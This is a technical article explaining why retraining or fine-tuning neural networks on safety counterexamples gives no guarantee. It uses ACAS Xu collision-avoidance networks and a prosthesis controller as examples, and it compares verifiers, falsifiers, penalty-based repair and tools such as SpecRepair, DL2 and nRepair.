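# Why retraining a neural network on its safety failures gives no guarantee

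## Safety properties, counterexamples and what a guarantee means

Neural network repair means changing a trained network so that it meets a requirement it used to violate, without ruining its performance on its ordinary task. Engineers usually try to do this with more training. They add inputs on which the network violates the requirement to the training data, or add a penalty for bad outputs to the training objective. Then they run gradient descent again, which adjusts the network's internal numbers in small steps to lower that objective. It is hard to discuss how much safer this makes the network until someone writes the requirement down exactly, and one of the best-studied cases where people have done so concerns aircraft.

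ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft that, in its original form, looks up what to do in a large table of scores. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, describe a table with 120 million discrete encounter states that takes over 2 GB, too much for certified avionics. They trained neural networks to reproduce it in about a thousandth of the space. Most later work examines an array of 45 small networks, one for each combination of the previous advisory and the time left until the two aircraft lose vertical separation. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, label these networks an early prototype, so faults in them are not evidence about any aircraft in service.

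Each network takes five inputs: the distance $\rho$ to the other aircraft (the "intruder"), the angle $\theta$ at which the intruder lies, the intruder's relative heading $\psi$, and the speeds $v_{own}$ and $v_{int}$ of the two aircraft. It produces five scores, one per advisory: clear of conflict (do nothing), weak left, weak right, strong left, strong right. The advisory with the lowest score wins. (Julian and colleagues' table uses the opposite convention, where the highest score is best.)

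Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, wrote ten requirements for these networks. The second of them, $\varphi_2$, runs like this in words: if the intruder is far away and much slower than one's own aircraft, "clear of conflict" must never get the worst score. In symbols, with $y_1$ as the score for clear of conflict:

$$\text{if } \rho \ge 55947.691,\; v_{own} \ge 1145,\; v_{int} \le 60, \quad\text{then}\quad y_1 \le \max(y_2, y_3, y_4, y_5).$$

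Distances are in feet and speeds in feet per second, so the intruder is at least 17 kilometres off.

### Networks, properties and counterexamples

An ACAS Xu network is a chain of simple steps. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of biases, and passes every resulting number through a rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative numbers by zero: $\sigma(z) = \max(0, z)$. There are six such layers of 50 units each, and a last layer without ReLUs that yields the five scores:

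$$N_\theta(x) = W_7\,\sigma(W_6\,\sigma(\cdots\sigma(W_1 x + b_1)\cdots) + b_6) + b_7.$$

The subscript $\theta$ stands for all the network's weights and biases, which are called its *parameters*, and is unrelated to the angle $\theta$. This network has 13,305 parameters. Training changes their values but not the form of the formula.

A *safety property* consists of an input set $X$ and a set $Y$ of allowed outputs. The network satisfies the property if $N_\theta(x)$ lies in $Y$ for every $x$ in $X$. For $\varphi_2$, $X$ is a five-dimensional box, because the networks' operating range also caps the distance and the speeds, and $Y$ contains every score vector in which $y_1$ does not exceed all the others. A *counterexample* is an input in $X$ whose output falls outside $Y$.

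Katz and colleagues found a counterexample to $\varphi_2$ for 35 of the 36 networks to which they applied the property. They then judged the behaviour acceptable because the networks have a strong bias towards repeating the previous advisory, so after a turn command they may keep preferring turns even when the intruder is far off. Even so, $\varphi_2$ later became a standard test case for repair methods. A safety property is a formal stand-in for what people want from the system, so the value of proving that a network satisfies it depends on how well the property was chosen.

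To search for counterexamples, or to train against them, one needs a number rather than a yes or no. A *satisfaction function* $f$ supplies it: computed from the output, it is negative exactly when the output lies outside $Y$. Bauer-Marquart, Boetius and colleagues (2021), in *SpecRepair*, use the following one for $\varphi_2$:

$$f(y) = \max(y_2, y_3, y_4, y_5) - y_1.$$

Suppose the network outputs $(120, 300, 310, 450, 440)$. Then $f = 450 - 120 = 330$, and the output is safe. If it outputs $(500, 300, 310, 450, 440)$, then $f = 450 - 500 = -50$. Clear of conflict has the worst score of the five, so the input that produced this output is a counterexample. The output $(400, 300, 310, 450, 440)$ gives $f = 50$ and also counts as safe, because $\varphi_2$ only forbids ranking clear of conflict last. However, the winning advisory is now "weak left", and the aircraft would turn unnecessarily.

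### Verifiers and falsifiers

Whether a network satisfies a property comes down to a single number, the smallest value that $f$ takes anywhere on the input set:

$$f^* = \min_{x \in X} f(N_\theta(x)).$$

The property holds if and only if $f^* \ge 0$. *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2023) uses this condition to distinguish two kinds of tool. A *verifier* finds a counterexample whenever one exists, so if it finishes without finding one, the property holds. A *falsifier* is fast and reports only real counterexamples, but it can miss some.

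A program can rule out a violation on infinitely many inputs to a ReLU network because each unit is either off, and outputs zero, or on, and passes its input through unchanged. Once the on/off state of all 300 units is fixed, the network is a linear function, and a standard linear programming solver can determine whether any input in the box leads to a forbidden output. However, there are up to $2^{300}$ on/off patterns. Katz and colleagues' algorithm, Reluplex, splits the problem into an "on" case and an "off" case only where it has to, and in their tests the nesting of cases stayed well below 300. They also proved that the general problem is NP-complete, which means no known algorithm avoids exponential running time in the worst case.

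Real verifiers fall short of the definition in two ways. First, they can run out of time. On the first of the ten properties, Reluplex took about 110 hours in total for 41 networks and timed out on the other four, leaving neither a proof nor a counterexample for those four. Second, they can give wrong answers because they calculate with rounded numbers. Katz and colleagues added safeguards against rounding error but say these do not guarantee correct answers.

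The tools have improved a lot since then. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports on seven of them, with benchmarks that include ACAS Xu and an image classifier with 138 million parameters. The classifier's inclusion does not mean that the tools can handle it. A tool earned 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and none for giving no answer, and it lost 150 for a wrong answer. The organisers generally do not know the right answer beforehand, so when two tools disagreed, they took the counterexample from the tool that reported a violation and ran the network on it. One run is enough to confirm a counterexample, but there is no such quick test for a claim that none exists, so one has to trust the tool. The competition also has a benchmark for testing the verifiers themselves, SoundnessBench,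 which was included again in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026).

A falsifier that finds no counterexample supports an even weaker conclusion. Every input it tries gives a value of $f$ that is at least as large as the minimum, $f^*$, so the lowest value found so far is an upper bound on $f^*$. If that bound is negative, the network is unsafe. If it is, say, $+3$ after a million tries, $f^*$ could still be $+3$ or $-50$. Boetius and colleagues ran a common falsifier, which follows the gradient of $f$ downhill from ten random starting points, on ACAS Xu networks that violate $\varphi_2$. It generally found no counterexamples. Another falsifier did find them and ran about ten times faster than the verifier; this speed is why people use falsifiers. SobolBox, a falsifier entered in the 2025 competition, also reports when a property appears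 to hold. Its description in the report by Kaulen and colleagues labels such answers "high-confidence but unsound".

### The repair problem

One of the failures Katz and colleagues found was a counterexample to their eighth property. This property required the network, after a "weak left" advisory and with a large vertical separation, either to continue advising weak left or to report clear of conflict. On at least one input, it did neither. Signs of the discrepancy had already appeared in simulations. Katz and colleagues announced retraining as the remedy.

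What would a successful remedy have to achieve? Boetius and colleagues write the repair problem as a constrained optimisation:

$$\min_\theta\; J(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(N_\theta(x)) \ge 0 \;\text{ for every } x \in X.$$

Here $J$ measures how badly the changed network performs its ordinary task. It can be the original training loss or the distance between the new parameters and the old ones. *Neural Network Repair with Reachability Analysis* (Yang, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2021) sets a threshold for performance instead of optimising it, but still treats performance and safety as separate requirements.

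A solution must be accurate and also satisfy the safety property. A network that outputs the scores $(0, 1, 1, 1, 1)$ for every input satisfies $\varphi_2$, but it would advise doing nothing even with another aircraft dead ahead. A network that matches the score table almost everywhere is still not a solution if it violates the property at a single point of $X$.

The difficulty sits in the words "for every $x \in X$". The box $X$ contains infinitely many points, so the problem has infinitely many constraints. (On a computer, which stores numbers to finite precision, the count is finite but far beyond enumeration.) A training run can only ever see finitely many inputs. What it gets is a *repair set* $x^{(1)}, \dots, x^{(n)}$ of counterexamples, perhaps with some safe inputs mixed in, and so the problem it actually works on is the smaller one:

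$$\min_\theta\; J(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(N_\theta(x^{(i)})) \ge 0 \;\text{ for } i = 1, \dots, n.$$

Meeting these $n$ constraints is necessary for solving the full problem but not sufficient. Counterexamples are rarely isolated. Yang and colleagues point out that a network may misbehave over whole continuous regions, which contain infinitely many counterexamples, and conclude that training on examples cannot guarantee safety, however much it improves robustness. One can search again after each repair and add any new counterexamples to the repair set, but this loop may never end.

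The original training had the same gap, because the score table has entries only at its grid points, while the networks accept any input between them.

### Four strengths of claim

"We retrained the network and it is now safe" can mean at least four things. In rising order of strength:

1. *The repair set is checked.* Someone ran the finished network on every input in the repair set and found $f \ge 0$ each time.
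2. *The repair set is guaranteed.* A proof, available before anyone runs the method, shows that whatever network it returns will satisfy the property on the whole repair set.
3. *The property holds on a region.* Every input in $X$, or in some stated continuous part of it, leads to an allowed output.
4. *The controller is safe in closed loop.* Operating over time, in its environment, with its own past decisions shaping its next inputs, it never reaches a dangerous state.

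Checking the repair set takes $n$ runs of the network and shows conclusively whether that network satisfies the safety property on those $n$ inputs. The result applies only to the network that was checked. A method could pass the check on a thousand networks in a row and fail on the next. Guaranteeing that the method will always repair the whole set requires a mathematical argument about how the method works.

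A claim about a region is also a claim about one network, and it can be proved in two ways. Some repair methods produce the proof as part of the repair (provable repair). Otherwise, a verifier can check the network afterwards, regardless of how its parameters were obtained. So a training method that guarantees nothing in advance, not even safety on its own repair set, may still produce a network that a verifier proves safe on all of $X$. "Retraining gives no guarantee" and "this retrained network satisfies $\varphi_2$" are therefore compatible, and treating them as contradictory causes much confusion.

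Proving properties of a network's individual outputs does not prove that the closed-loop system is safe. Each of the ten ACAS Xu properties concerns a single run of a network and restricts the scores it may give for a set of inputs. In flight, the system runs once a second, the geometry changes as the aircraft turns, and a different one of the 45 networks may take over. Katz and colleagues proved that all 42 networks they tested never choose "clear of conflict" when an intruder is straight ahead and closing. Bak and Tran then tested whether the aircraft avoid each other, and simplified the problem by assuming perfect sensors, instant obedience to every advisory and an intruder that only flies straight. Within about a minute, their method found encounters that end in a near mid-air collision, which they define as less than 500 feet of horizontal distance with no vertical separation. In one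 of these encounters, the aircraft was already moving clear of the intruder's path when the advisories turned it back in.

They did prove a narrower case. If the own aircraft flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second and the encounter state is rounded to a grid before it reaches the networks, no collision is possible under the same ideal assumptions. The proof covered 3.7 million cases, took 32 minutes, and applies only to the rounded system. The original system has a collision at 964 feet per second, just below that speed range.

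Random simulation would very likely have missed that. Earlier evaluations of the system had used 1.5 million simulated encounters, so Bak and Tran ran a hundred batches of that size for encounters in which the vertical separation shrinks over time. The batches averaged 0.07 unsafe encounters each, so at least 93 of the hundred contained none.

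## How networks are retrained and fine-tuned on counterexamples

Katz and colleagues announced retraining as the remedy for the faulty ACAS Xu network. Retraining usually follows a procedure that dates back to at least 2010. Engineers collect inputs on which the network fails, specify the correct output for each, mix these examples with other data, run gradient descent, and stop when the result looks good enough. Every step rests on an assumption, and the assumptions are easier to see in a case less tidy than a table of scores.

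In *Safe Robot Learning in Assistive Devices through Neural Network Repair*, Majd, Clark and colleagues (2023) studied a network that controls a powered lower-leg prosthesis. It takes the angles and angular velocities of the thigh and shin over a short window of sensor readings and outputs an ankle angle. They trained it to imitate recordings of a healthy person walking. This training did not enforce any limits on the ankle angle, so they imposed limits afterwards. The simplest limit, made artificially strict for their simulations, was that the ankle angle $y$ must never exceed 10 degrees. A satisfaction function for this limit is $f(y) = 10 - y$.

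### Collecting the failures

Majd and colleagues found violations through ordinary testing. They ran the network on recorded walking data and noted where the output broke the limit. Verifiers and falsifiers can also find violations, and people who use the system in the field may report more failures.

The source of the counterexamples determines which failures end up in the repair set. Recorded data yields failures that resemble the recordings. *VERIFAI* (2019) describes a toolkit for testing AI-based systems that offers a choice of search methods. Its "passive" samplers are suited to finding a diverse set of failures, while its "active" samplers efficiently produce many similar ones. A verifier returns whichever counterexample its search reaches first. In every case, the engineer assumes, without proof, that the known failures resemble those still undiscovered.

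### One target for many allowed outputs

Ordinary supervised training needs a target for each input, such as "dog" for a photograph of a dog, because the loss measures how far the output is from that target. A safety property defines a set of allowed outputs but doesn't specify which of them should be the target.

Suppose the prosthesis network outputs 13 degrees when the property allows at most 10. The walking data may not supply a safe target, because the person's own ankle may have gone past 10 degrees at that moment. Someone then has to choose a new target, and Majd and colleagues labelled their counterexamples by hand. A target of 10 stays closest to the natural gait but leaves no margin, while lowering it to 8 adds some margin but distorts the step more. Squared error, a common loss for this kind of task, also penalizes outputs above and below the target equally. With a target of 10,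 an output of 10.1 is unsafe and has a squared error of 0.01, whereas an output of 7 is safe and has a squared error of 9. Gradient descent therefore pushes the safe output toward 10 much more strongly than the unsafe one.

Counterexamples to another of their constraints are harder to label. While the thigh angle is between −2 and −0.5 degrees, the ankle angle must stay out of the band from 1 to 3 degrees, as a doctor might require to protect a joint. Outputs on either side of the band are allowed, and an output of 2 degrees is equally close to both sides. If similar inputs get targets on opposite sides, a network trained with squared error will tend towards the average, which can lie inside the band. Retraining and fine-tuning did worse on this constraint than on the others, though Majd and colleagues do not attribute the failures to the labels. In a shorter paper, *Certifiably-correct Control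 Policies for Safe Learning and Adaptation in Assistive Robotics*, Majd, Clark and colleagues (2023) list the missing labels as the first pitfall of both methods, but they consider the lack of any guarantee more critical.

*Repairing Deep Neural Networks Based on Behavior Imitation* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduces BIRDNN, a tool that automates the labelling, and tests it on ACAS Xu networks. For each counterexample, BIRDNN finds the $k$ sampled safe inputs whose outputs are closest to the bad output. It uses the average of those outputs as the new target if that average satisfies the property. Otherwise, it uses the single closest safe output. If the violating region contains no safe inputs, the tool samples from a slightly larger region.

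The check on the average is necessary even for $\varphi_2$, which requires that clear of conflict not get the worst score. The outputs $(450, 460, 300, 300, 300)$ and $(450, 300, 460, 300, 300)$ are both safe, but in their average, $(450, 380, 380, 300, 300)$, clear of conflict has the worst score, so $f = 380 - 450 = -70$. With the check, BIRDNN's targets always satisfy the property. They may still be poor advice for the aircraft, because they are based only on the network's own outputs for nearby inputs.

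Neither a penalty in the loss nor a second version of BIRDNN requires target outputs. The BIRDNN version picks the neurons whose values differ most between safe and unsafe inputs (ten in the main experiment) and searches for better weights for those alone. It uses particle swarm optimisation, in which a group of candidate settings moves repeatedly towards the best ones found so far. This requires no gradient, so the score can combine the share of counterexamples that still violate the property with the drop in ordinary performance.

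### Starting again or carrying on

Once the examples have targets, there are two ways to train on them. Retraining discards the network's weights and trains a new network from scratch on the original data plus the counterexamples. Fine-tuning keeps the weights and continues gradient descent on a small set that contains the counterexamples. (Usage varies. Liang and colleagues call the particle-swarm search "fine-tuning", and their "retraining" starts from the existing weights.)

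Majd and colleagues tried both methods on the prosthesis. Fine-tuning took 8 to 25 seconds on average, depending on the constraint, and retraining took 101 to 180 seconds. Both are fast enough for a network with three hidden layers of 32 units, but for a large network the difference can determine which method is practical. *A Comprehensive Study of Deep Learning Model Fixing Approaches* (You, Mo and colleagues, 2025) used a ready-trained classifier for ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs, because training one from scratch required too much computation.

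Retraining also requires the original data, which the person doing the repair may not have. The training data for ACAS Xu is not public. Liang and colleagues therefore sampled 10,000 new inputs, 90% of them safe and 10% counterexamples. On the safe inputs the existing network's own outputs can serve as targets, so the old network stands in for the lost data. The training loss then has two parts, which they weighted equally:

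$$\tfrac12\,(\text{error on the relabelled examples}) + \tfrac12\,(\text{error on the ordinary examples}).$$

If the second part is missing, nothing in the loss preserves the network's old behaviour, and the network may lose some of it, which is usually called forgetting. Majd and colleagues fine-tuned on the counterexamples alone. To limit overfitting, they used a small learning rate ($10^{-4}$) and trained the top layer first, then the others for only a few epochs (passes through the data). Even so, under a constraint on how fast the ankle may move, fine-tuning turned about 2.5% of the test inputs from safe to unsafe, averaged over 50 runs, compared with 0.3% for retraining. Under the 10-degree limit, the figures were 0.95% and 0.65%, a gap smaller than the variation between runs.

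Liang and colleagues argue the opposite, that retraining is more likely than fine-tuning to introduce new faults because it changes all the weights indiscriminately. But they mean fine-tuning that alters only a chosen subset of the weights, while Majd and colleagues' version changed them all. The terms "retraining" and "fine-tuning" reveal little about how many weights change, how much they change, or whether ordinary examples remain in the loss. The two positions are compatible if the damage depends mainly on these factors.

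### Deciding when to stop

Majd and colleagues trained until every counterexample in the repair set satisfied the constraint. Training is not guaranteed to reach that point. If it does, the result is a checked repair set, the weakest of the four claims described earlier. Liang and colleagues stopped when safety had not improved for ten epochs. This rule always ends the run but can leave violations unrepaired.

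A repair can look better than it is if engineers use part of the test data for the repair itself or choose the final network by its test score. You et al. found these practices in some earlier repair methods. In their own comparison, they used separate data for training, repair, choosing the final version and testing.

### Adding counterexamples to the training set

Pulina and Tacchella described an early version of the full loop in *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks* (2010). They trained a small network to predict one coordinate of the position of an industrial robot's hand from the angles of the robot's six joints. All 141 training examples had positions within 0.35 metres of the centre of the workspace, and the network's typical error was 2.4 centimetres, which they considered very satisfactory. Their verifier still found joint angles for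 which the network predicted a position more than 0.55 metres from the centre.

The verifier replaces the network with a coarser approximation that outputs intervals wide enough to contain the network's true outputs. Sometimes the approximation violates the property at an input where the real network does not. Normally, such a "spurious" counterexample is only a reason to refine the approximation and try again. Pulina and Tacchella also added these safe inputs to the training set, reasoning that the network might be weak in the same places as the approximation. They report that the resulting networks were safer.

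*Counterexample-Guided Data Augmentation* (Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018) applied the idea to networks that detect cars in road scenes. The researchers wrote an image generator controlled by 14 numbers, which set the background, the cars and their positions, and properties such as brightness. The program chooses values for these numbers, renders the picture and runs the detector on it. If the detector misses too many cars or reports too many false ones, the program adds the picture to a retraining set as a counterexample. This avoids the label problem, because the generator placed the cars and so has their exact positions.

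The program also logs the settings behind each failure in an "error table". Analysing the table can reveal a pattern, such as white cars driving away on forest roads, and direct the search towards similar pictures. In the experiments, adding counterexamples worked better than the traditional practice of adding rotated, cropped or recoloured copies of the training images. All the pictures were synthetic, so the results do not establish how much the method helps on photographs of real roads.

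### Adversarial training

A repair set goes stale. Once the weights have changed, the old counterexamples may be harmless while new ones have appeared elsewhere. Adversarial training deals with this by searching for new failures at every training step. The usual target is an image classifier that goes wrong when someone changes the pixels very slightly. With $L$ as the ordinary training loss and $m$ examples $(x_i, y_i)$, the objective is

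$$\min_\theta\; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\; \max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} L\big(N_\theta(x_i + \delta),\, y_i\big).$$

The inner maximum is the worst that any change $\delta$ of size at most $\epsilon$ can do to example $i$. The outer minimum runs over the network's parameters. In practice each step attacks the current network on a batch of examples, then updates the weights to do better on the attacked versions. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues published a cheap attack for this purpose in 2015, which moves every pixel by $\epsilon$ in whichever direction raises the loss:

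$$\delta = \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(N_\theta(x), y)\big).$$

In 2018 Aleksander Madry and colleagues used a stronger attack that takes several smaller steps. A ten-step attack needs ten extra gradient computations for each update, so training takes roughly eleven times as long as ordinary training.

The new examples need no manual labelling here either, because a tiny change to a picture of a dog is assumed to leave it a picture of a dog. The weak point is that no practical attack computes the inner maximum exactly. The attack is therefore a falsifier in the sense defined earlier, and the network trains only on the failures it finds. Dong, Wang and colleagues (2020) note in *Towards Repairing Neural Networks Correctly* that networks retrained on attack-generated examples are typically more robust than before, but that attacks adapted to the new network often still succeed.

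### When failures are scarce

Retraining is harder when a deployed system has only a few known failures. In *Few-Shot Guided Mix for DNN Repairing* (2020), Ren, Yu and colleagues argued that a network fine-tuned on so few examples easily overfits them, getting those examples right without improving on similar ones. Their method uses the failures to decide how to distort the ordinary training images. For each misclassified image, it searches for a blend of operations, such as rotation and contrast adjustment, that makes the network classify the image correctly. It then fits a probability distribution to these blends, draws new blends from it, and applies them to the training images. The network continues training on both the originals and the distorted copies.

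To test this, Ren and colleagues degraded a standard set of test images, gave each method 1,000 images that the network now misclassified, and scored it on the other misclassified images. Plain fine-tuning on the failures got 13.7% of those right, and guided mixing got 26.9%. An existing method that picks its blends at random reached 22.3%, so much of the gain came from distorting images at all. When all the methods could also use the original training data, random blending came within a percentage point of guided mixing.

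### What speaks for these methods, and who uses them

Retraining and fine-tuning require only that a network can be trained. You et al. compared sixteen repair methods on five image classifiers, the largest with 249 layers. Three of the six methods that retrain or fine-tune the whole network ran acceptably on all five. Neither of the two methods that repair selected layers did, and one of those works only on networks with at least three consecutive fully connected layers. The whole-network methods also corrected the most wrong predictions on test images, an average of 14.8%, compared with 6.0% for the layer methods and 7.3% for methods that adjust individual neurons.

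They also introduced more errors, turning an average of 1.9% of test images from right to wrong, about twice the rate for the layer methods. A method that can run on a large network may not work well on it. One method that fixed over 70% of the errors of a small digit classifier fixed under 3% on a harder task with a bigger network, and on ImageNet it lowered the classifier's accuracy by more than ten percentage points. For large networks, You and colleagues recommend fine-tuning on augmented data, and one of the two methods they name is guided mixing. It improved accuracy slightly on all five classifiers, though the ImageNet run took more than 25 hours.

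These results concern wrong predictions on images that each have one correct label, so the label problem did not arise, and none of the methods had to satisfy a property over a region. Even for this easier task, a recent interview study cited by You et al. found that industry does not use the published repair methods. Practitioners doubted that the methods were effective, because researchers had tested them on different data under different conditions. They also feared that a repair would damage other properties of the network, such as robustness or fairness.

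## Replacing a safety constraint with a penalty in the loss

Adding a penalty to the training loss removes the need to choose a target output for each counterexample. The penalty is zero while the output is allowed and grows as the output moves further outside the allowed set.

In the repair problem, $f(N_\theta(x^{(i)})) \ge 0$ is a hard constraint, so good performance on the ordinary task cannot make up for a violation. Plain gradient descent cannot handle such a condition, because all it does is lower a single number. The penalty method therefore builds the condition into that number:

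$$J(\theta) + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mu_i \cdot \max\big(0,\, -f(N_\theta(x^{(i)}))\big).$$

$J$ is the task loss, and the weight $\mu_i$ sets how much a violation on counterexample $i$ counts relative to $J$. For the prosthesis whose ankle angle must not exceed 10 degrees, $f(y) = 10 - y$. An output of 13 degrees adds $3\mu$ to the loss, an output of 10.1 adds $0.1\mu$, and an output of 7 adds nothing. The penalty pushes down only the first two outputs, and only until they reach 10 degrees, whereas squared error with a target of 10 would also push the 7 up.

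Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, explain that adding constraints to the loss is popular because standard training software can minimise the result directly, the method needs little more than differentiability, and each training step takes about as much computation as before. But they argue against it for non-negotiable requirements. Once the requirement is one term in a sum, training can produce a network that violates it in exchange for better task performance.

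### An example with one parameter

Suppose the whole "network" is a single number $\theta$, the task loss is $\theta^2$, and safety requires $\theta \ge 1$. The task loss alone would drive $\theta$ to 0, so the best safe choice is $\theta = 1$. With a linear penalty, training minimises

$$\theta^2 + \mu \cdot \max(0,\, 1 - \theta).$$

Below $\theta = 1$, the slope of this function is $2\theta - \mu$, which is zero at $\theta = \mu/2$. A weight of $\mu = 1$ therefore puts the minimum at $\theta = 0.5$, which is unsafe. For every $\mu \geq 2$, the minimum is at exactly $\theta = 1$.

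Squaring the penalty changes the answer. The slope of $\theta^2 + \mu \cdot \max(0, 1-\theta)^2$ below 1 is $2\theta - 2\mu(1-\theta)$, so the minimum is at

$$\theta = \frac{\mu}{1+\mu}.$$

This misses the limit by 0.1 at a penalty weight of $\mu = 9$ and by 0.01 at $\mu = 99$, and it violates the constraint at every finite $\mu$.

At $\theta = 1$ the task loss has a slope of 2, which pulls $\theta$ downwards. The linear penalty pushes back with strength $\mu$ however small the violation is, so a weight of 2 is enough to hold $\theta$ at 1. The squared penalty pushes back with strength $2\mu(1-\theta)$, which shrinks to zero with the violation, so it balances the task loss's pull before $\theta$ reaches 1.

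The linear penalty has a kink at $\theta = 1$, which can keep gradient descent from converging. With $\mu = 4$ and a step size of 0.1, $\theta$ ends up jumping between about 0.89 and 1.11, so whether the result is safe depends on when training stops. Smaller steps shrink the jumps. The squared penalty has no kink, but a large weight makes it very steep on the unsafe side. At $\mu = 99$, step sizes of 0.01 or more make gradient descent overshoot, and $\theta$ never settles.

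In a network with thousands of parameters, a large penalty weight can make the loss steep in some directions while it stays shallow in others, so no single step size suits them all. This is called ill-conditioning. The lecture slides of MIT OpenCourseWare's *6.252 Nonlinear Programming* recommend increasing the penalty weight at a moderate rate, because a fast increase speeds up convergence but makes ill-conditioning more likely.

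### Finding a weight that works

The threshold of 2 in the example is the slope of the task loss at the safe solution. For a real network, nobody knows this slope before solving the problem, so people try one penalty weight after another. Ramirez and colleagues give the example of a classifier that could use at most half of its parameters, where finding an acceptable penalty weight took seven full training runs.

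A reader can also learn little about a safety requirement from the penalty weight $\mu$ that replaces it. Anyone can check whether the finished network meets a limit of "at most 10 degrees." Lowering $\mu$ from 5 to 3 may relax that limit as much as raising it to 11 degrees would, but the change looks like routine tuning.

Sometimes no penalty weight gives the solution to the constrained problem. Ramirez and colleagues give the example of minimising $\cos x$ for $x$ between 0 and $\pi/2$, subject to $\sin x \le \epsilon$. With $\epsilon = 0.5$, the solution is $x = \pi/6$. Minimising $\cos x + c \sin x$ instead gives $x = \pi/2$ for every weight $c$ below 1, which violates the constraint. Every weight above 1 gives $x = 0$, where $\sin x$ is well below the limit but $\cos x$ is as large as possible.

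The penalty that fails here, $c \sin x$, is cruder than the one defined above because it rewards lower values of $\sin x$ even when the limit is already met. Ramirez and colleagues exempt classical penalty methods, which penalise only the violation, from their criticism. Their example supports the exemption, since $\cos x + \mu \cdot \max(0, \sin x - 0.5)$ has its lowest point at $\pi/6$ once $\mu$ is above about 1.73.

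Gradient descent may still not find that minimum. Near $\pi/2$ the sine curve is almost flat, so the penalty hardly changes with $x$, while $\cos x$ keeps falling. With $\mu = 10$, a run that starts above $x \approx 1.47$ moves to $\pi/2$ and stays there, violating the limit by 0.5. A larger weight narrows this range of starting points but never eliminates it. Flat gradients are one reason training can fail to repair its own counterexamples.

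### Translating logic into a loss

Writing a penalty by hand is easy for "at most 10 degrees" but harder for requirements that combine several conditions. *DL2* (Fischer, Balunović and colleagues, 2019) automated this step. The user states the property as a logical formula, and the tool turns it into a loss using a few rules. A comparison $a \le b$ becomes $\max(a - b, 0)$. "And" becomes addition, because a sum of non-negative terms is zero only if all of them are zero. "Or" becomes multiplication, because a product is zero if any factor is zero.

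The ACAS Xu property $\varphi_2$, written as a formula of this kind, requires that $y_1 \le y_2$ or $y_1 \le y_3$ or $y_1 \le y_4$ or $y_1 \le y_5$. DL2's rules turn this into

$$\max(0, y_1 - y_2)\cdot\max(0, y_1 - y_3)\cdot\max(0, y_1 - y_4)\cdot\max(0, y_1 - y_5).$$

For the unsafe output $(500, 300, 310, 450, 440)$, the factors are 200, 190, 50 and 60, so the loss is 114 million. The satisfaction function is $-50$ for the same output, so a linear penalty based on it would be 50. Both penalties are zero for exactly the same outputs, but a weight that suits one would be far too large or too small for the other.

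DL2 can also search for new violations during training. For each example in a batch, it follows the gradient to a nearby input that breaks the property, or comes as close to breaking it as the search can get, and then updates the network on that input. This extends adversarial training to properties other than "the label must not change". For example, Fischer and colleagues tested a property requiring that a picture of a car, and every slightly altered version of it, score higher for "truck" than for "dog".

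In all 16 combinations of property and image dataset tested, DL2 increased the share of cases that met the constraint, in several from 0% to over 99%. The share reached 100% in only one combination. For a property about how the output should change along the line between two images, it reached 42% and 53%. Accuracy on the ordinary task usually changed by a few percentage points or less, but in one combination it fell from 92.8% to 81.1%.

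Fischer and colleagues prove that, for a given input and given parameters, the translated loss is zero if and only if the property holds. The theorem does not imply that training will bring the loss to zero, or that the search around each image will find the worst violation.

### Raising the weight until the violation is gone

SpecRepair chooses the penalty weight automatically. It first runs a falsifier, which searches the input set for the point where the satisfaction function $f$ is lowest. The search continues past the first negative value because Bauer-Marquart and colleagues found that severe violations led to more successful repairs.

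SpecRepair first gives each counterexample a linear penalty with a weight of 1. It trains the network on the original loss plus the penalties, then runs it on the counterexamples again. It doubles the weight of every counterexample that is still unsafe and resumes training from the current parameters. In the $\theta^2$ example, one doubling would be enough, because a weight of 1 gives $\theta = 0.5$ and a weight of 2 gives $\theta = 1$. For a network, further doubling may never help, for instance when the counterexamples require conflicting changes to the parameters.

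If all the known counterexamples are gone, the falsifier searches again. If it finds no new ones, SpecRepair runs a verifier, ERAN, on the whole property. ERAN may prove the property, find a counterexample that requires more training, or stop without an answer. This loop is not guaranteed to end. Boetius and colleagues prove termination only for problems simpler than neural network repair.

Training with the penalty produces a candidate network, and the proof that this network is safe comes entirely from the verifier, ERAN.

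### How the penalty methods compare

Bauer-Marquart and colleagues tested SpecRepair against DL2 and against nRepair, a tool by Dong and colleagues that also lowers a measure of violation but doesn't retrain the network. nRepair runs a verifier on the property's input region. If the proof fails, it splits the region in two and tries again on each part. When it cannot split a part any further, it takes a counterexample from that part and finds the neuron whose output most affects the violation. It then sets that output to a constant that reduces the violation. It repeats this, on the same neuron or others, until the verifier proves the part is safe or nRepair reaches its limit on changes.

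nRepair produces a set of modified copies of the network, each for one part of the input region. A gate sends each input to the right copy and sends inputs from outside these parts to the original network. In Dong and colleagues' own tests on ACAS Xu, nRepair repaired 98.5% of the parts and changed about 3 of the 300 neurons for each. The repaired system agreed with the original network on 97.5% of sampled inputs that were already safe. If an input falls in one of the few parts that nRepair could not fix, the system can at least raise an alarm.

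Bauer-Marquart and colleagues compared the tools on three benchmarks. The first used ACAS Xu networks that violate $\varphi_2$ or other properties. The other two used image classifiers for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and CIFAR10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. For these classifiers, the property was robustness around one given image, meaning that no change of up to 0.03 to any of its pixels may alter the predicted class. Bauer-Marquart and colleagues ran ERAN on every tool's final networks, so "repaired" in the table means that ERAN proved the property. The percentages are the median accuracy of the repaired networks.

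| Benchmark | SpecRepair | nRepair | DL2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (36 cases) | 28 repaired, 99.5% | 29 repaired, 87.6% | 3 repaired, 93.4% |
| MNIST (100 cases) | 100 repaired, 96.0% | 84 repaired, 97.3% | 10 repaired, 91.9% |
| CIFAR10 (100 cases) | 88 repaired, 69.6% | cannot run on this network | 100 repaired, 61.8% |

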